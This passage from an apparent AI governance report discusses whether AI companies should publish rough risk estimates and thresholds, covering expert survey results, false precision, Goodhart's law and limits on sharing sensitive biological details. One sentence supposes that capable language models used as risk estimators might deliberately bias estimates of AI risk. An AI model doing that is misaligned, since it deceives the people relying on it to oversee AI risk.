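Some variety is useful. The experts in the survey supported having several types of threshold for different purposes (1.13) and harmonising thresholds internationally (1.14). Both would be possible if, for example, every company used computing power to decide which models to test, a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, and a risk threshold to help decide whether to release a model. At present, companies use different types of threshold for the same purpose.

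Bengio and colleagues suggest that this diversity may reveal which approaches work best. That would be useful, but someone would have to compare the results. There is no common measure of success, so if no catastrophe occurs, every company can believe that its approach worked.

### Should companies publish rough numbers now?

The main argument for publishing rough estimates is that people can criticise and improve them. If a company estimates that 50 groups a year would try to use its model for an attack, a police force or intelligence agency can say that the figure is far too low. A promise to keep risk at an acceptable level is too vague to correct in this way. Jackson and colleagues add that building a risk model is useful even before it contains any numbers, because it makes people state their assumptions and shows where evidence is missing.

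A rough estimate can also be good enough for a decision. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster per year. If its estimate is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the company knows the risk is too high, because even the low end is above its limit. If the estimate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the limit falls inside the range, so the company needs more evidence or a rule for cases of doubt. In both cases, the range is more informative than a single figure.

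Several rough models can be better than one. Weather forecasters and climate scientists combine models with different assumptions. Two models of AI risk might give different estimates of the total damage but both predict that checking customers' identities would prevent more of it than filtering their questions. A company could act on that ranking without knowing which estimate was right.

The main objection is that numbers can look more reliable than they are. Workshop participants warned that adding detail to a risk model can give a "false sense of accuracy" when the data is poor, because each extra step may depend on another guess. Experts who understand both AI and a field such as virology are scarce, so some researchers have experimented with language models as substitutes. This makes estimates easier to get, but they may reflect gaps in the training data, and more capable models might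 eventually bias estimates of AI risk deliberately.

Rough estimates may also be too low, because analysts can model only some of the ways a disaster could happen. Participants suggested that many current methods in effect produce a lower bound on the total risk. If the estimates for the modeled scenarios are sound, a total above the limit is a good reason to stop, but a total below it is a much weaker reason to continue, because the missing scenarios might push it over. Companies would naturally prefer to publish totals below the limit, so they should also list the scenarios they left out.

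Numbers can also direct attention to whatever is easiest to count, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Participants in the public consultation liked this measure because it is quantifiable and correlates with what a model can do, but more of them complained that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Developers can also train capable models with less computing power as their methods improve. In the survey, the experts agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law (1.20), the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If regulators rewarded companies for publishing any number at all, companies might publish more figures that are easy to count and fewer estimates of harm.

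Much of the disagreement depends on what happens when an estimate exceeds a limit. On average, the experts neither agreed nor disagreed (0.00) that this should automatically prevent a release, but they strongly agreed (1.49) that the company should examine the model further before deploying it. Koessler and colleagues likewise argue that a risk threshold can inform a decision without determining it. The case for publishing rough numbers is therefore strong if they trigger closer scrutiny, but much weaker if a low number is enough to approve a model.

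Who produces the numbers also matters. Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the first risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them with independent information. They also thought that anyone who helps a developer with its model should not later audit that model. Because a precise account of the easiest route to a biological weapon could help an attacker, participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies.
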